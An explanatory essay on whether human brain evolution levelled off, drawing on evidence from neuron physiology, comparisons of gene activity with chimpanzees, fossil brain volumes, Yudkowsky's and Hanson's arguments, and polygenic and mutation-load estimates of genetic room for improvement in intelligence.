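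NOTCH2NL also seems to have multiplied separately in chimpanzees and gorillas, as Real and colleagues report, so extra copies alone can't explain the human brain. Egyes and Gokhman (2026), in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat*, add that the selective pressures behind the genetic changes that enlarged the cortex remain poorly understood. The experiments show that the copies affect growth, but not that they spread because they made brains larger.

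### Unusual membranes in human neurons

The electrical properties of neurons have changed too. Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues (2021) recorded from large neurons in layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex, in ten mammals ranging from the Etruscan shrew to humans. In nine of the species, larger neurons had more ion channels per unit area of membrane. Larger neurons are also more widely spaced, so a given volume of cortex had the same number of channels across these species. Human neurons did not fit this pattern, and *One Disorder, Two Brains* puts the conductance of a given volume of human cortex at about a quarter of what the pattern predicts.

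Neurons spend energy pumping back the ions that pass through their channels. Mark Harnett, who led the study, suggested in MIT News's *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* that having fewer channels left human brains more energy for other things, such as more complex connections. Nobody has shown where the saved energy goes. The human tissue came from people having surgery for epilepsy, and the closest human relative in the comparison was the macaque. If chimpanzees have equally few channels, the change would be at least as old as the ancestor they share with humans.

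The upper layers of the cortex have changed differently. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) reviews recordings in which neurons fired 200 pulses at 70 per second. By the end, pulses in human neurons still rose at 75% of their original speed, compared with 56% in rodents. Human sodium channels recover faster after each pulse, which keeps later pulses rising quickly. But the sodium and potassium currents also overlap more, so each pulse probably uses more energy. These neurons seem to have become more reliable but less efficient, while those in layer 5 may have saved energy.

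*Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* reported in 2016 that the membranes of upper-layer human neurons hold half the usual electrical charge at a given voltage. Holding less charge lets the voltage change faster, which would speed up signals. Tore and colleagues still say this result needs confirmation, and recordings from human layer 5 neurons did not show it.

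Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, also work differently in the two parts of the cortex. Human upper-layer neurons have mechanisms that help distant branches communicate with the cell body, but in layer 5 the distant branches are more isolated than in rodents, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*. If selection favoured this isolation, better communication can't be an improvement for every neuron. Each kind of neuron may instead have become better suited to a particular job.

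Some changes seem to make up for others. One fast-firing type of human interneuron, which restrains other neurons, has a cell body that responds slowly. *Adaptations of the axon initial segment in fast-spiking interneurons* found that the part of the axon where pulses begin has fewer of the potassium channels that hold a pulse back. This lowers the voltage needed to start a pulse and offsets the delay. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* gives a possible reason for the slow cell bodies. Their membranes leak less, which saves energy and gives each incoming signal a larger effect, but also makes the cell bodies slower and more sensitive to noise.

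Many of the largest differences are between humans and mice, whose ancestors separated from ours some 90 million years ago. A cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex has about 25,700 neurons, compared with 137,600 in a mouse. *Of mice and men* reports that interneurons make up 30% of these neurons in humans and 12% in mice. The dendrites of a typical upper-layer neuron total 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. Mahon notes that longer dendrites are common in large-brained species, so some of these differences probably come from brain size rather than anything peculiar to humans.

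### The most common cortical neurons changed fastest

Comparisons with chimpanzees give better evidence of recent change. Starr and Fraser (2025), in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*, compared gene activity in more than a million neurons from six mammals. They found that common types of neuron usually change more slowly than rare ones, probably because a harmful change in a common type does more damage. Across 14 types in one part of the cortex, the rank correlation between how common a type was and how much it differed between humans and marmosets was −0.84, where −1 would mean that the more common of any two types always differed less.

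Starr and Fraser used gorillas as a reference to find which changes happened in the human line. The change on the human branch is (HC + HG − CG)/2, where HC is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, HG the difference between humans and gorillas, and CG the difference between chimpanzees and gorillas. For example, if HC = 10, HG = 12 and CG = 8, the human branch accounts for (10 + 12 − 8)/2 = 7 of the 10 units that separate humans from chimpanzees, and the chimpanzee branch accounts for the other 3.

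On the chimpanzee branch, common neurons had changed slowly as usual, with a correlation of −0.77, but on the human branch the correlation was only −0.19. The main exception was the most common type, the upper-layer neurons that link different areas of the cortex, which had changed much more than expected for such a common type.

Neurons can evolve quickly because selection favours the changes or because selection has stopped removing them. If selection had relaxed, gene activity in these neurons should vary a lot from person to person. Among 25 people, it varied less in these neurons than in any other type. This suggests that selection favoured the changes and now preserves the result, though selection may have been relaxed for a period in the past.

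Starr and Fraser then looked at 233 genes with strong links to autism. In the upper-layer neurons, the activity of these genes in humans was much more likely to be below the chimpanzee level than above it. Diet, age or other circumstances could cause such a difference in brain tissue, so they also studied organoids made from fused human and chimpanzee cells. Each cell had both sets of genes in the same surroundings, so differences in activity between the two copies would come from differences in the DNA. If the changes had no effect on fitness, they should raise and lower the activity of the human copies about equally often. But of the 32 autism-linked genes whose activity had changed on the human branch, the human copy was less active in 27. Genes that had changed on the chimpanzee branch showed no such bias.

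One of these genes, DLG4, is 40% as active in humans as in chimpanzees. Losing one of the gene's two copies would halve its activity, to 50% of the normal chimpanzee level in a chimpanzee and 20% in a human. If autism appears below some level between 20% and 40%, the same mutation would cause it in the human but not in the chimpanzee. Starr and Fraser propose that selection may have made autism more common in this way.

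Selection would not have lowered the activity of these genes unless lower activity brought some benefit. Starr and Fraser suggest that it might have slowed brain growth after birth or helped with language. It might also have corrected a problem that larger brains had created, such as an imbalance between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them. The ape samples included only four to seven animals per species, but this is still the best direct evidence that selection recently altered human neurons. It is still unclear whether the change improved them in general or only restored a balance.

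### The argument from stable cells and changing brains

The contrast between stable cells and changing brains suggests the following argument:

1. A mechanism that has reached its optimum stops changing.
2. The core mechanisms of the cell stopped changing long ago.
3. The mechanisms of the brain were still changing recently.
4. Therefore, brains had not reached their optimum.

The conclusion follows from the first and third statements alone. The stability of cells is only an illustration, and a doubtful one, of what reaching an optimum might look like. The genetic code seems to have stopped changing mainly because so much depends on it, and most enzymes are far slower than physics allows.

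The comparison also sets parts of cells against a whole organ. Ion channels are cell parts, like ribosomes, and they too have changed little. The number of neurons is a feature of a whole organ, like the length of a leg, and organs often change size while their cells work as before. Comparing parts with parts and organs with organs removes much of the contrast between cells and brains.

There is good evidence that human brains were changing, at least in gene regulation, extra gene copies and upper-layer neurons. The electrical evidence is weaker because, without chimpanzee neurons to compare, nobody can tell whether the electrical changes happened in the last 6 million years or the last 25 million.

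The weakest statement is that a mechanism at its optimum stops changing, because a trait can keep changing as it follows a moving optimum. In 1977 a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major left mostly large, hard seeds, which favored deeper beaks, and the average beak of one finch species became deeper within a generation. Some years later, heavy rains brought small seeds, the optimum shifted toward smaller beaks, and the average beak became smaller again.

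A rough calculation suggests that brains could have tripled in size while staying almost exactly as large as was best for reproduction at the time. Tripling over about 100,000 generations means growing by 0.0011% per generation. If selection closed 1% of the gap between the average brain size and the best size each generation, the gap would settle at 0.11%, where closing 1% of it offsets each generation's growth in the best size. That is about 1.5 millilitres in a brain of 1,350 millilitres. If selection were ten times weaker, the gap would be 15 millilitres.

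Even on this calculation, the growth of the brain is good evidence that earlier brains were not at a physical limit, provided that larger brains were also more capable. If the best size rose from 450 to 1,350 millilitres, then brains of 450 millilitres were far below what neurons could do, even if they were at their fitness optimum. The growth of the brain so far is not evidence of how much further brains could improve.

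A post on the blog Technically Exists (2018) tries to close this gap. It says that brains took about 50 million years to go from rat-like to chimpanzee-like, but only about 5 million more to become human. It argues that such a fast and gradual process was unlikely to end exactly when civilisation began. An ending in the 12,000 years since farming started would indeed be a coincidence, because they make up only about 0.2% of those 5 million years. But the process could have ended well before farming without any coincidence, and evidence from the fossil record is needed to tell whether it did.

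### How to tell improvement from other kinds of change

Each explanation for a change in the brain predicts something different, and researchers can already test some of these predictions in organoids, hybrid cells and animals.

| Why the brain changed | What one should find |
|---|---|
| It became better overall | Undoing the change makes some abilities worse and none better |
| It moved along a Pareto front | Undoing the change makes one thing worse and another better |
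| One change made up for another | Undoing either change does harm, but undoing both does little |
| Random drift | Changes in both directions about equally often, with little effect when undone |
| Biased DNA repair | Mostly changes from A or T to G or C |
| Relaxed selection | Unusually large differences between living people |

By these standards, tests have ruled out drift and relaxed selection reasonably well for the autism-linked genes, but nobody has yet separated the other possibilities. The upper-layer neurons fire more reliably but use more energy, which looks like a move along a Pareto front. The change in the fast interneurons looks like compensation for another change. The explanation probably differs among the accelerated regions.

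An overall improvement is the hardest of these to demonstrate. Researchers would have to measure everything that affects fitness, including energy use, growth and disease risk, and organoids can't show how well a person would think. The most practical next step is to record from chimpanzee neurons and to reverse several human changes together. If human neurons were faster, more reliable and more energy-efficient than chimpanzee neurons, that would be strong evidence that selection had recently produced a better design. Existing results suggest a mixture of gains and losses.

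### Hanson's comparison with metabolism

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks how an evolved brain could be so general, and finds a possible answer in the metabolism of single-celled organisms. A microbe makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment. This takes extra resources, but it lets many different sets of enzymes produce the same result. A mutation that disables one set often leaves another working, so the organism can keep changing without dying and may come across a useful new combination.

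Hanson illustrates the point with circuits made of logic gates, simple switches that combine signals. Circuits with sixteen gates evolve new functions easily, but circuits with four do not, because there are too few ways to wire four gates to perform the same function. Spare parts connect designs that fitness valleys would otherwise separate. Hanson argues that skeletons adapt more slowly and painfully because animals have no spare bones to try in new positions.

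Hanson suggests that brains may be more like metabolism and contain a very large set of mental tools that can be connected in many ways. Evolution would search among the combinations over many generations, and each person would search among them while learning. He thinks this would explain why a child's brain starts with many connections and later prunes them, why practised tasks use less of the brain, and why some people manage well after losing half of it. It could also explain how human abilities began to grow so much faster with little change in brain structure. Once people had enough tools to copy one another reliably, culture could search for new combinations far more quickly than genes.

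If Hanson is right, brains are less likely than the genetic code to be locked in or stuck at a poor local optimum. Selection could improve them by reconnecting or adjusting existing tools, which fits the evidence that human brains changed mainly in numbers, timing and gene activity. But his evidence is indirect. Pruning and recovery from injury show that a brain can reorganise itself during life, but its genes may still be hard to improve. The mutations linked to autism also suggest that parts of the system have little redundancy, since losing one copy of a gene can alter development.

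A brain full of spare tools would also be wasteful at any particular task. Hanson guesses that someone with a computer emulation of a human brain could remove 50% to 90% of it for many jobs before performance suffered too much. If so, a brain built for a single job could be much smaller than ours or need far fewer resources. The human brain could still be near its fitness optimum, because human ancestors had to do many jobs, including some that none of their own ancestors had done.

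## Does the fossil record show human brain evolution levelling off?

Fossil skulls suggest that human brains stopped growing long before civilisation began. Average brain size in *Homo sapiens* shows no clear upward trend over the last 300,000 years, and it has probably fallen in the last 10,000. Brain size therefore doesn't fit the coincidence the blog post describes, in which evolution stopped just as farming started. It is harder to tell from fossils whether intelligence also levelled off, because a brain can improve without growing, and skulls preserve little besides its size and outline.

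### Brain volumes over seven million years

Researchers estimate the size of an extinct species' brain by measuring the space inside its skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles the volumes in this table. The dates are approximate.

| Species | When it lived | Average (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | – | 1 |
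| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3.3–2.1 million | 461 | 400–560 | 9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3–1.6 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.9–1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.6–0.1 million | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
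| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, ice age | 300,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| Living people | Today | 1,330 | – | Over 500 |

Brain volume in living people has a standard deviation of about 150 millilitres, so most people have between 1,000 and 1,600 millilitres. The average human brain is about 3.3 times as large as the average chimpanzee brain, which is 405 millilitres.

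Two late species did not follow the trend toward larger brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of about 500 millilitres. *Homo floresiensis* lived on an Indonesian island about 100,000 years ago and had a brain of about 430 millilitres, yet Mahon notes that it made sophisticated tools. A larger brain was evidently not best for every human relative, even when Neanderthal and human brains were at their largest.

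### Brains grew within species

The averages could have risen in two ways. Each species might have kept the same brain size while new, larger-brained species replaced old ones, or brains might have grown gradually within each species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested these possibilities with 285 skulls. Many of the dates, body weights and species labels are uncertain, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees. Within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. Once the researchers accounted for this growth and for body weight, they found no further link between a species' date and its brain size.

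One would expect this if evolution worked on ordinary differences between individuals, as the breeder's equation assumes. Such evolution requires no sudden leap when a new species appears.

Püschel and colleagues also found that the increase in brain size sped up over time, from slow in early australopiths to fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* likewise found that brain size relative to body size rose at an accelerating rate. The acceleration is less certain than the growth within species, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no body-weight estimate of their own and Püschel's team drew plausible weights for them at random.

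Studies of brain volume alone show a less regular pattern. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 233 fossils and found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until near the end of the last ice age. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) also found that growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago, but found steady growth after that.

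If Gingerich is right, brain size hardly changed for 800,000 years and then began to rise again. An observer 700,000 years ago could have concluded that human ancestors had reached their limit at about 950 millilitres. The present plateau has lasted less than half as long, so its length alone is poor evidence of a ceiling.

### Growth was far slower than selection allows

The brain tripled in size over 3 million years, or 120,000 generations, which averages about 0.0009% per generation. At that rate, a brain of 1,000 millilitres gains less than a hundredth of a millilitre in a generation. Brain size changed more than 2,000 times as fast in the guppy experiment.

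This growth required very little selection, according to the breeder's equation. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, so the average rose by about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the parents of each generation had to be only 0.0002 standard deviations above the mean. So people whose brains were one standard deviation larger than average had about 0.02% more surviving children, or one extra child in 5,000. In the fastest period that DeSilva and colleagues identified, when brains grew fast enough to more than double in a million years, the advantage was still only about 0.04%.

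These are net figures, and brain size may have moved up and down much faster over short periods. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than 1,000 times the long-term rate. Comparing individual skulls probably exaggerates this estimate, but if it is even roughly right, most of the changes cancelled each other out.

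Such slow growth suggests that brain size stayed close to an optimum that was rising slowly. If each additional standard deviation of brain size had steadily brought 1% more surviving children, brains could have tripled in about 2,200 generations, or 55,000 years, as long as heritable variation lasted. So a lack of time doesn't explain why brains were not larger.

Some of the growth may not have come from selection for larger brains. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) compared six models of evolution with measurements of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. Models of random change or stability usually fitted the size and shape of the braincase better than models of steady selection in one direction.

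A rough calculation suggests that chance alone, known as genetic drift, was not enough to triple brain size. With an effective population size of 10,000 and a heritability of 0.5, drift would typically move the average by about 2.4 standard deviations in either direction over 120,000 generations, while a tripling is a rise of about 11 standard deviations. Selection that keeps changing direction could also produce a pattern that looks random.

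Hubbe and Harvati's method also makes steady selection hard to detect. The skulls form only five or six groups along each line of descent, and the comparison penalises complicated models. Without that penalty, steady selection fitted the main trends in shape better than the other models did. The researchers acknowledge that they may have too little data to test models in which a trait moves towards an optimum, the kind that the slow growth rate suggests.

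### Did thinking keep bringing high returns?

Yudkowsky argues that brains would not have grown if the returns on thinking had been falling steeply. The body can use energy for the brain, the immune system or any other organ, and he reasons that near a fitness optimum, a little extra energy should add about as many offspring wherever it goes. If it added more through the immune system, selection would favour animals whose brains used less energy.

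Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. Evolution could then produce a smaller brain with the same output, or use the saved energy for more thinking. Yudkowsky compares this to buying more efficient light bulbs. People whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting, but people with dim rooms may add so many lamps that their bill goes up, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

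Yudkowsky assumes that human ancestors acquired more efficient ways of processing information. If they had already been thinking as well as they needed to, the greater efficiency would have led to smaller brains. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that more thinking still substantially improved fitness, and that larger brains still allowed substantially more thinking.

A simple model shows the consequences. In it, the amount of thinking, T, is brain size multiplied by efficiency, and the biological burden of a brain is proportional to its size. The table gives the effect of doubling efficiency under three benefit curves. Its last column shows how far the burden of each unit of brain would have to fall to triple the best brain size if efficiency stayed the same.

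| Benefit of thinking | Best brain size if efficiency doubles | Cost needed to triple brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Rises like √T | Twice as large | 58% of the original |
| Rises like log T | Unchanged | 33% |
| Levels off, like 1 − 1/T | 29% smaller | 11% |

The best brain size doubles under the square-root curve, even though each extra unit of thinking adds less than the one before. Brain growth is therefore evidence only against returns that diminish faster than those of the logarithmic curve.

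The argument also assumes that the burden of extra brain tissue, measured in lost offspring, did not fall. Human ancestors began to eat more meat, made tools for processing food and later cooked it, all of which could have made a large brain easier to feed. Nobody knows how far the burden fell. A fall to a third seems possible over 3 million years, and it would have tripled brain size even if the benefits followed the logarithmic curve. A fall to a ninth is harder to believe. The growth of the brain is reasonable evidence that the benefits had not levelled off completely, but it doesn't show that they stayed high.

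Yudkowsky says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the measured ratio is 3.3. His figure is closer to the ratio between living people and their earliest known relatives, which is about 3.6 based on *Sahelanthropus*. The correction hardly affects his argument, which depends only on brains having grown. It slightly strengthens another of his points, that human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

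He thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because enlarging an ape's brain would not have taken selection millions of years. Selection for better algorithms and selection for larger brains might also have reinforced each other, since an improved algorithm is more useful when it runs on more neurons. The slow growth in brain size fits this view, but if it is right, brain size is a poor measure of how intelligence changed. Tattersall and colleagues note that before about 2.8 million years ago australopiths were making stone tools, a skill beyond any living ape in the wild, with no accompanying increase in brain size.

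### Stronger selection could hide falling returns

Yudkowsky also argues that if each improvement had been much harder to achieve than the last, improvements should have come at longer and longer intervals. He sees no such slowdown in the fossil record, where brain size grew at a roughly steady or slightly increasing rate.

But selection for intelligence may have become stronger as human ancestors came to depend on it more. If selection became ten times stronger while each improvement became ten times harder to produce, intelligence would still have risen at a steady pace. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably became stronger, and that this may explain the upward curve.

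He replies, as he argued earlier, that mutations must have kept bringing real advantages, or they would rarely have spread. He adds that if selection was very strong, humans must be far more intelligent than chimpanzees.

But later mutations could still have raised intelligence by less than earlier ones. Yudkowsky allows this exception only for competition for mates, though competition for food or status could have the same effect. Suppose an early mutation raised intelligence by ten units and gave its carriers 1% more children. If competition for food or status later became fiercer, a mutation that raised intelligence by one unit might also have brought 1% more children, and so spread just as fast.

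He also argues that if returns were falling, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Many species have evolved poisons, for example, and none is far ahead of all the others. By his reasoning, chimpanzees should by now have some simple form of language.

For most of the last million years, humans had close competitors. Brain size increased independently in at least three lines of *Homo*, according to Tattersall and colleagues, and Neanderthals survived until about 40,000 years ago. Chimpanzees may have stayed behind because larger brains gave no net advantage in their way of life. The large gap between humans and other living animals partly results from extinctions, so it is weak evidence that the returns from larger brains stayed high.

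### When did brains stop growing?

*Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva et al., 2023), a reply to critics, gives an average braincase volume of 1,458 millilitres for 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago. Fourteen later Neanderthals average 1,459. The two lines had separated hundreds of thousands of years earlier, and both seem to have gained much of their brain size after the split.

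The close match between the two averages could reflect similar trade-offs rather than a shared physical limit, since both groups had similar diets, large bodies and slow-growing children. Some individuals in both groups had brains of more than 1,700 millilitres, so the averages were below the largest size a human body could support. Yudkowsky also points out that some people today have unusually large heads and that their mothers survived giving birth to them. He concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution.

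He also concedes in a footnote that the returns on intelligence may recently have levelled off so sharply that more efficient brains became smaller. In that case, either extra intelligence no longer brought as many extra children, or extra brain tissue no longer brought as much extra intelligence. He adds that people could still have been getting cleverer. The concession follows from his own reasoning that growing brains are evidence of high returns, since a halt in growth would then be evidence that returns have fallen.

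The evidence that human brains stopped getting larger is fairly good. DeSilva and colleagues found no trend in *Homo sapiens* brain size between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago. A critique of their work, *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (Villmoare and Grabowski, 2022), also found no significant change over the last 300,000 years. If brains had kept growing at the earlier average rate, they would have become about 12% larger over those 12,000 generations. A change of that size should be visible in a good sample, although early skulls are scarce.

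Püschel and colleagues found that brain size increased within *Homo sapiens*, but they measured it relative to body weight. Human bodies became lighter during the last 50,000 years, so brains could have become relatively larger without growing. Their method also lets the trend in other species influence the estimate for each species, which could make *Homo sapiens* appear to follow the general pattern more closely than it did.

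### Have brains shrunk in the last 10,000 years?

DeSilva and colleagues (2021) combined data from 985 skulls and estimated that human brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago, some 50 times faster than they had grown. They suggested that people in large societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely more on group decisions and on knowledge held by others or in writing. They compared this to ants, whose colonies solve problems that no single ant could.

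Villmoare and Grabowski objected that such a change could not be dated from this sample. More than half of the skulls came from the last century, and only 23 were between 1,000 and 5,000 years old. Farming and complex societies also arose at different times in different places, so a single worldwide date is a poor test of the explanation. When they kept only *Homo sapiens* and replaced the skulls from each century with their average, the fall disappeared.

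DeSilva and colleagues replied that this method gives a single unusual skull from one century as much weight as hundreds of skulls from another. In their corrected data, recent people average 1,304 millilitres, 154 less than people of the ice age. In an older survey of 5,288 skulls from 122 populations, the average was 1,349 millilitres, which would make the decline about 110 millilitres.

The shrinkage is probably real, because separate studies have found it in Europe, Africa, East Asia and Australia. More recently, *A morphological analysis of the modern human frontal bone from Hahnöfersand, Germany* found that people of the last 11,700 years have smaller frontal bones, on average, than people of the late ice age. It is much less certain that the shrinkage began 3,000 years ago. The amount of shrinkage is also uncertain, because the few surviving ice-age skulls may not represent the whole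 population.

Smaller bodies explain only part of the change. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that a 5-kilogram fall in average body weight would reduce brain volume by only 22 millilitres. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that people in the central Mediterranean were smallest about 6,500 years ago and then gradually grew larger again. If brains began to shrink 3,000 years ago, smaller bodies are an unlikely cause, at least in that region.

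Poor childhood diets could have reduced brain growth without any genetic change, but modest selection would also have been enough to make brains smaller. Average brain size would fall by one standard deviation in 400 generations if people with brains one standard deviation smaller had only about 0.5% more surviving children.

Smaller brains did not necessarily make people less intelligent. Yudkowsky gives the correlation between brain size and IQ as about 0.3, so a brain one standard deviation smaller goes with an IQ about 4.5 points lower on average. Shrinking by that amount would have lowered IQ by 4.5 points only if brain size caused the whole difference and the relationship held across thousands of years. Brains could also have become more efficient and offset the loss. Ancient DNA is more direct evidence of changes in intelligence, since it can show whether gene variants linked to intelligence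 became more or less common.

*Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that culture and technology advanced while brains shrank. But writing and larger populations would have brought progress even if individuals had become slightly less able, so this progress is weak evidence that brains improved.

### Brain shape kept changing

Brain shape kept changing after size levelled off. Hubbe and Harvati found that the braincase became relatively taller and broader along the line to *Homo sapiens*, and that the trend continued into recent people even as overall size fell. Neanderthals had equally large brains in long, low skulls. *Functional craniology and brain evolution* attributes the rounder human skull mainly to an enlarged parietal bone, which covers the upper sides and back of the brain. It reports no extinct species with an intermediate shape.

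The difference appears early in life. *The shape of the human language-ready brain* describes research comparing skull growth in humans and chimpanzees. During the first year after birth, the parietal region and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, expand relative to the rest of the brain in humans but not in chimpanzees. The brain largely determines the skull's shape at that age, so a rounder skull probably does reflect a differently proportioned brain.

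That reorganisation could have raised intelligence without making brains larger, but no one has shown that it did. A model of random change fitted the main trend in skull shape far better than a model of steady selection, but this comparison has the same problems with small samples and penalties for complicated models. Hubbe and Harvati also measured the outside of the skull, where brow ridges and muscle attachments affect the results. They recommend repeating the analysis on the inner surface, which follows the brain more closely.

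## What do genetic differences between people say about the room for improvement?

Genetic differences between living people can help show whether human intelligence has room to improve. If there are harmless gene variants that raise intelligence and that only some people carry, a person who had all of them would be well above average without any new mutation. How far above average depends mainly on how many such variants exist and whether their effects still add up when one person has most of them.

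### How much of the variation is genetic?

Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who have the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variants that differ between people. Both kinds of twin usually grow up in one home, so researchers attribute the extra resemblance of identical twins to their extra shared DNA. They calculate heritability by doubling the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) reproduces results from about 4,000 pairs of British twins. Their scores for general ability correlated at 0.67 in identical pairs and 0.43 in fraternal pairs, so the heritability is 2 × (0.67 − 0.43) = 0.48.

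The heritability of intelligence rises with age, from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.6 in adulthood, according to *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance*. When researchers measure common variants directly, those variants account for a heritability of only about 0.20. Part of the gap comes from rare variants, and part from short, unreliable tests.

Heritability describes differences between people under their current conditions, and it sets no limit on what better conditions could do. Height is highly heritable, yet Europeans became almost two standard deviations taller as food and hygiene improved. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade between 1932 and 1978, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

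### Predicting ability from DNA

A polygenic score is a sum of many small genetic effects. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people, estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the result, and add up the estimates for the variants a new person carries.

One of the most accurate genetic scores for cognitive ability comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). Among British volunteers in the UK Biobank health study, it correlated at 0.41 with results on a 13-question reasoning test and accounted for 16.4% of the variation. Earlier scores accounted for about 11%. The score is part of a commercial product and its makers have kept the method secret, so nobody else can rebuild it. However, a score made from public data gave a similar pattern.

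Such a score can predict well for reasons that have little to do with brains. Parents who pass on variants linked to high test results may also provide more books or a better school. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they have the same parents and chance decides which of each parent's two gene copies each child receives. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin et al., 2025) made this comparison in British fraternal twins and found a much bigger drop in predictive power than the 2026 study did.

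| Study and trait | Unrelated people | Siblings | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction*, reasoning test | 0.41 | 0.36 | 88% |
| Lin and colleagues, adult general ability | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |
| Lin and colleagues, adult height | 0.61 | 0.53 | 87% |

Family status explains part of the drop in the twins. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for parents' jobs, education and income, the average share that remained across all their cognitive and educational measures rose from 57% to 78%. The size of the drop also differs between studies for unknown reasons. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* (2026) found no systematic link between the size of the drop and children's ages or the type of school system.

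Even by the lower figures, the sibling who inherits the higher score tends to do better, so some people do have variants that raise ability, at least in present conditions. It is harder to show that these variants do no harm. The 2026 study checked 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores went with fewer attention problems and fewer psychotic-like symptoms, and with no increase in autistic traits. In British siblings, higher scores also went with lower rates of high blood pressure. These results are reassuring for well-fed people with modern medicine, but they don't show whether the same variants increased the brain's need for food, or whether their carriers would have survived a famine.

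### Mutation load

People still carry variants that lower ability partly because new ones keep arising. About one in 100 million DNA letters changes each generation, so a child is born with about 60 new mutations among six billion letters. Most have no effect, but selection removes the slightly harmful ones slowly, so every population carries a stock of them.

The number of ability-lowering mutations people carry depends on how quickly new ones arise and how quickly selection removes them. Suppose each generation adds one such mutation for every ten people, and each mutation reduces its carriers' number of children by 0.1%. Selection then removes 0.1% of the existing copies per generation. The number of copies levels off at 100 per person, because selection then removes 0.1 copies per person each generation (100 × 0.001), as many as new mutations add. If each copy lowers ability by 0.05 standard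 deviations, the average person is 5 standard deviations below someone with none. If each mutation instead reduced the number of children by 0.2%, the average person would carry 50 copies and be 2.5 standard deviations below someone with none.

The numbers are invented, but in general, the less a small loss of intelligence mattered to reproduction, the further mutations would have pulled the average down. Harmful mutations whose effects fall below the drift barrier can even spread to the whole population.

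The clearest evidence for such a load comes from rare mutations. *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes a study of 14,133 people from Sweden, Estonia and Finland. Ganna and colleagues looked for extremely rare mutations that disrupt or damage a protein, in genes where selection normally removes such changes. Each one was associated with about three months less education, and with more than twice that if the gene was especially active in the brain. Harmful deletions or duplications of longer stretches of DNA were associated with 7.6 months less. About a third of the people had schizophrenia, but the result held when the researchers analysed that group separately.

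Education is only a rough measure of ability, and these mutations are too uncommon to lower the average much. About a quarter of the people studied had a disruptive mutation and about a quarter had a damaging one. At three months of schooling each, removing them all would add only about a month and a half to the average. If mutation load leaves a lot of room for improvement, most of it must come from thousands of weaker variants.

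### The headroom argument

Hsu argues that genetic variants that lower cognitive ability leave enormous room for improvement. He suggests that about 10,000 variants affect this ability and that the less common version of each usually lowers it. In his example, each unfavourable version has a frequency of 10%, so an average person has 1,000 of them. Someone three standard deviations above average in ability has about 900, and someone three below has about 1,100.

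The room for improvement is large because favourable and unfavourable variants mostly offset each other, which keeps most people close to the average. With N variants, each unfavourable with probability p, the average number of unfavourable ones is Np and the standard deviation is only √(Np(1 − p)). In Hsu's example, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is √900, or 30. A person with no unfavourable variants would therefore be 1,000/30, or about 33, genetic standard deviations above the mean. If heritability is 0.5, one genetic standard deviation equals 0.71 standard deviations of the trait, so that person would be about 24 standard deviations above the mean on the trait.

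| Number of variants | Frequency of the unfavourable version | Average number carried | Genetic standard deviations to zero | Standard deviations of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 33 | 24 |
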